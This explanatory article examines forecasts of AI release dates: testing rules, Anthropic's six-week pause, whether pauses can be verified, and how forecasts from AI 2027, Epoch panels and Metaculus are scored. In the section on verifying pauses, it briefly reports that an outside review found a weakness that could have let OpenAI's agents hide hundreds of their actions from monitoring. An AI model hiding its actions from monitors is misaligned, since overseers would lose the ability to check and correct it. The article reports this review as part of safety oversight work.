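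If testing rules used a compute threshold, a forecaster who could estimate models' compute would know in advance which ones need testing. A capability threshold is harder to use, because even the developer may not know that a model has crossed it until the tests are done.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would have stopped models much less often. According to Tech Trenches, the text that surfaced in October would let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Few releases would meet that test, so the bill by itself would add little delay to a typical forecast.

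Mandatory testing might not add much delay either. thezvi says the major developers already test their models before release and use outside testers, and worries that neither tests nor audits would have any real force. If a developer can publish poor results and release the model anyway, the law delays the release only for as long as the tests take. A regulator that could demand repairs and a second test would cause fewer but much longer delays, depending on how often models failed.

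### Can outsiders verify a pause?

To confirm a delay, an outsider needs to know the original date, the new date and the reason for the change. For Anthropic's pretraining run, the company supplies all three. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

Anthropic's share prospectus is partial evidence that the delay is real, since it mentioned the delay a month before Amodei did. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the filing gave no dates, and Hindustan Times reports only one reason for the delay, protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei later added alignment, which may also have been a reason from the start, but we can't confirm that from the filing.

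Part of the Mythos hold is easier to check. Anthropic announced the model in April and selected users had access to it, so outsiders could see that it existed two months before the general release. They have to rely on Amodei's account for February and March.

Outside reviewers can find out more, though not everything. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, but according to thezvi, the companies have not fully kept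 that promise, partly to protect trade secrets.

A developer could make its next delay much easier to verify by giving an auditor its planned dates in advance. The auditor could later confirm how far a date had moved without publishing the schedule. This wouldn't prove why the date moved, because a company whose data or chips were late could call the wait a safety measure.

### What waiting costs, and the case against it

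Amodei answers that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company has a three-month lead, six weeks is half of it. In October he similarly said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

A long gap between releases would also soon hurt Anthropic's sales. Its prospectus shows that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The company can postpone pretraining for a few weeks while it sells new versions of existing models, but a very long voluntary pause is unlikely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The six-week delay is a small exception.

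Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether the delay was costly. It rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, so some funds had to buy them whatever they thought of the delay.

Critics of a legal speed limit have other objections. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator but has no way to keep the regulator honest. He also expects established companies, which can pay for large legal teams, to shape the rules and shut out newcomers. Others doubt that rivals would join in. One sceptic told Scientific American that Elon Musk would never slow down, and Google kept releasing models through the autumn.

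Amodei rejects a complete stop because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He believes the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and he supports other measures to hold China back. He estimates that lead at six to 12 months at most, so if every American developer matched the six-week delay, they would use up an eighth to a quarter of it.

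The objection about rivals matters for forecasts of when anyone will reach a given capability. Suppose two companies are each equally likely to reach it on any day in the next six months. If one of them then waits six weeks, the expected date of the first success is delayed by only about 18 days, because the other company may get there first. With four companies, the delay is about a week. A rule that held all of them back for six weeks would delay the expected date by the full six weeks.

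## How accurate have schedule forecasts for AI been?

Judging a forecasting method takes many cases and a fixed way of scoring them, because a single forecast can be wrong due to an unexpected pause or right by luck, however good or bad the method is.

### How to score a dated forecast

The forecaster first defines the event and chooses the source that will show whether it has happened. "OpenAI's website offers GPT-7 to paying users in the United States" leaves much less room for argument than "OpenAI releases GPT-7". She then gives a probability distribution, or at least a median and an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the event comes before the range and a 10% chance that it comes after.

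Interval coverage is the share of events that fall inside the stated ranges. It should be about 80% for 80% ranges, but only over many forecasts. With ten independent events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges would contain six or fewer of them about one time in eight. Coverage is also easy to manipulate, because someone who gives eight ranges a century long and two a minute long will probably score exactly 80%.

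A proper score removes that temptation, because a forecaster can expect her best result by stating what she really believes. One proper score for an 80% range is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance from the range to the event

The distance is zero if the event falls inside the range, and lower scores are better. Extending the late end of the range by a week adds one point to the score, but subtracts ten if the event comes later still. The extension therefore lowers the forecaster's expected score only if she thinks the chance of such a late event is above 10%, so the best end date is the one after which she thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening.

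Suppose that Ana and Ben forecast the same release:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range | Score if released in week 12 | Score if released in week 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Week 11 | Weeks 9–13 | 4 | 24 |
| Ben | Week 20 | Weeks 11–29 | 18 | 18 |

If the release comes in week 15, Ana scores worse than Ben even though her median is closer, because she was too confident. If it comes in week 12, she scores much better than he does because her range is narrow.

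This score doesn't work for an event that may never happen. The forecaster can instead give a probability p that it happens by a deadline. The Brier score is then a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who gave an 80% chance that Anthropic would release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 would score 0.64, because Anthropic didn't, whereas always answering 50% scores 0.25.

### Dates from companies

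Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but never did. This is the clearest failure among the dates companies have set for their own models, though Anthropic may have been right about what it could build and wrong only about the release.

Meta's error was closer to the opposite. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta's models would push the frontier within about a year. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, well within the year, but it trailed rival models in coding. Meta didn't claim to have reached the frontier until it released Muse Wonder in October, about 15 months after his statement. If one accepts that claim, Zuckerberg was either right or about three months too optimistic, depending on how loosely one reads "about a year". He also had to predict his rivals' progress, because the frontier kept moving while Meta caught up.

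When companies have missed their release dates, they have usually been late, as defence programmes usually are. The sample is tiny, though, and companies may meet more of the dates they keep private.

Executives' predictions about capability are harder to score because they seldom define the target. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates "mostly false". Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, and asked for a more precise definition and intermediate predictions that others could check.

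### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with enough numerical predictions to be graded later. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario forecast.

That average covers some very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
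- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The valuation prediction was wrong only about the date, since the valuation did reach the predicted level, but late. The same could in principle be true of the SWE-bench prediction. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* warns that a one-month delay to a single release could change whether a near-term prediction is judged correct. But the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was still only about 81%, so this prediction was more than six months too early.

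The result also depends on which forecast is graded. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published on a graph. The published curve contained an error, so a test of the underlying model would use the corrected line, though a critic could reasonably grade the group on what it published.

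In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to adjust its dates. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Removing a bad miss raises the average even if progress hasn't sped up. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI that can replace a company's human software engineers would arrive in mid-2027, rather than early 2028 at 60%.

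By November the scenario looked too slow on one measure, how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR's study of Anthropic is right, the speed-up has reached the level the scenario predicted for five months later. Other experts had expected much less. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, compared with METR's estimate of about two.

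Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from other data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Both findings could be correct, because METR's main measurement at Anthropic used well-specified tests, whereas Naam looks at messier work. But they show that a forecast of test scores can come true well before a forecast of useful work that seems to follow from it.

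AI 2027's timeline also didn't match every author's forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says it was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, predicted events too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. His later scenario has mostly been too early, so there is no obvious correction to apply to the next one.

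Short, specific predictions are easier to grade but still need judgement. The State of AI Report (2026) graded its own ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how much credit a partial hit gets.

### Panels of forecasters

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The last column of this table is the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent expected, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

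| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
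| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were good, and only SWE-bench Verified fell short. The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but the forecasts would still have been too low with the correct one, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Revenue helps to pay for chips, so a forecast of future budgets based on the same expectations would probably have been too low as well.

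These respondents were not especially cautious about AI. Half of them expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in three areas. The medians were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

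A more recent panel was too cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for AI experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 for the public. The best model at the start of the survey had a horizon of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

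The experts' answer implies 1.2 doublings of the horizon in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That rate is close to METR's average since 2019, but the horizon had been doubling much faster since 2024. Most of the panel probably either relied on the older trend or expected a slowdown.

Their forecast of a date looks even more cautious. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 2028. When capability turns out higher than forecast, as in these cases, the dates forecast for a given capability are too late. Individual forecasters have made the same mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its writer's mid-January forecast of time horizons, which already looked clearly too conservative in early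 March.

The panel's final score may depend on which version of METR's test counts. In November, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of its own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

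Question wording can also change what a panel is predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panellists when most of them will agree that AGI exists, so their answers are partly forecasts of opinion. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise an earlier report because of an error involving this kind of framing.

### Metaculus and general AI

Metaculus is a platform where anyone can submit a forecast and update it. Two of its best-known questions are when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general AI" will appear. The second has stricter conditions, including some for robotics.

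Sarma and colleagues give a rough figure of about five years away for the medians on such questions in 2025, which implies around 2030. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives February 2028 for weakly general AI and July 2033 for general AI, as of about February 2026. By 26 July, Metaculus's own list showed August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI.

The forecast date for general AI moved about three years later and then nine months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved six months later. Neither event has happened, so nobody can yet say whether these forecasts were too early or too late. Even a sound forecast can keep moving later. If weakly general AI had the same chance of arriving every month, the median forecast date would stay the same distance in the future until it arrived.

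### Why the record is thin

Sarma and colleagues identify several gaps that better calculations would not fix. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI successfully, and skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to vaguer events decades away. AI researchers know the field but usually have no training in forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on how much weight each group deserves. Most influential models were each built by a single team, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them, though a routine check could catch mistakes like the incorrect graph in AI 2027.

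Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target that manufacturers felt they had to meet. A company's release date can also become a target, so meeting it may show determination rather than skill at forecasting.

Few of these forecasts stated in advance which factors they depended on. Companies give dates without disclosing the chips, budgets or test results behind them, and a Metaculus median combines the views of people who may disagree about every cause. When such a forecast is wrong, the error doesn't show which assumption to correct.

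The exceptions are more useful, even when they turn out to be wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model of when training compute would be enough for AI that could transform the economy, and Tom Davidson later built on it. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both were close on spending and the price of computing power. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that error alone would produce a forecast of 7.4 years for a millionfold rise in effective compute, instead of 5.1.

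Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast could be checked more than a year before its predicted date. He estimated that AI makes coding about twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that AI could replace human software engineers once coding is 20 times as fast. Reaching that speed would take just over four doublings, until about May 2028. If he is right, the first doubling, from a 100% gain to 200%, should make coding three times as fast by mid-January 2027.

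Naming a forecast's drivers also helps show why it has changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons had grown faster and partly because he now thought a one-year horizon would be enough, rather than three years. At his four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

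Forecasters can also say how a particular result would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters made predictions conditional on several hypothetical results. If one of those results occurs, others can check the matching forecast without guessing what the participants would have said.

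### What a fair backtest would need

A backtest puts a method at some past date and lets it use only what was public then. For the three main methods, that means:

| Method | Information to freeze | Event to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trend | Estimates of training compute published by that date | First known run above a set number of FLOP |
| Announced budgets | Contracts, spending and construction progress | Opening of a data centre of a set size |
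| Capability trend | Test scores and the version of the test in use | First released model above a set score |

All three should also predict one shared event, such as each developer's next new base model, because otherwise the method with the easiest target will look best. A simple baseline, such as the average gap between past base models, belongs in the comparison too. The result is then

skill = 1 − (method's average score / baseline's average score)

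If a method averages 18 points on the range score and the baseline averages 24, its skill is 25%. A skill of 0% would mean that using information on chips, contracts or test scores had made the forecasts no more accurate than the baseline.

The analyst has to select the events by a rule, such as "every model that a developer has announced", before looking at the outcomes. Hindsight can also bias the choice of measure. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, so nobody could have used it to make a forecast in 2022. It also became popular partly because it had produced a neat trend, so testing it on those same years would overstate how well it predicts.

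Even a steady trend may not predict well outside the range where it was measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and compared the estimates using proper scores. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A backtest should report its results separately for different parts of the scale.

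Forecasts need a separate allowance for changes to the test. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in how METR's first two scales stretch would take about 31 systems measured on both, but his sample has only seven.

Small samples limit what a backtest can show. Four developers that each release a new base model every nine months would produce only about 11 releases in two years. Forecasting each release every month would add many scores but few independent tests, and one chip shortage could delay several releases at once. A backtest could therefore expose a method that fails badly but probably couldn't rank two good ones.

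The analyst also has to decide in advance how to treat pauses. Since August 2026, the AI Futures group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, so a late arrival doesn't prove such a forecast wrong if a company paused. The backtest could score only forecasts of actual calendar dates, or subtract the length of pauses by a fixed rule. Deciding case by case afterwards would let a forecaster explain away almost any miss.
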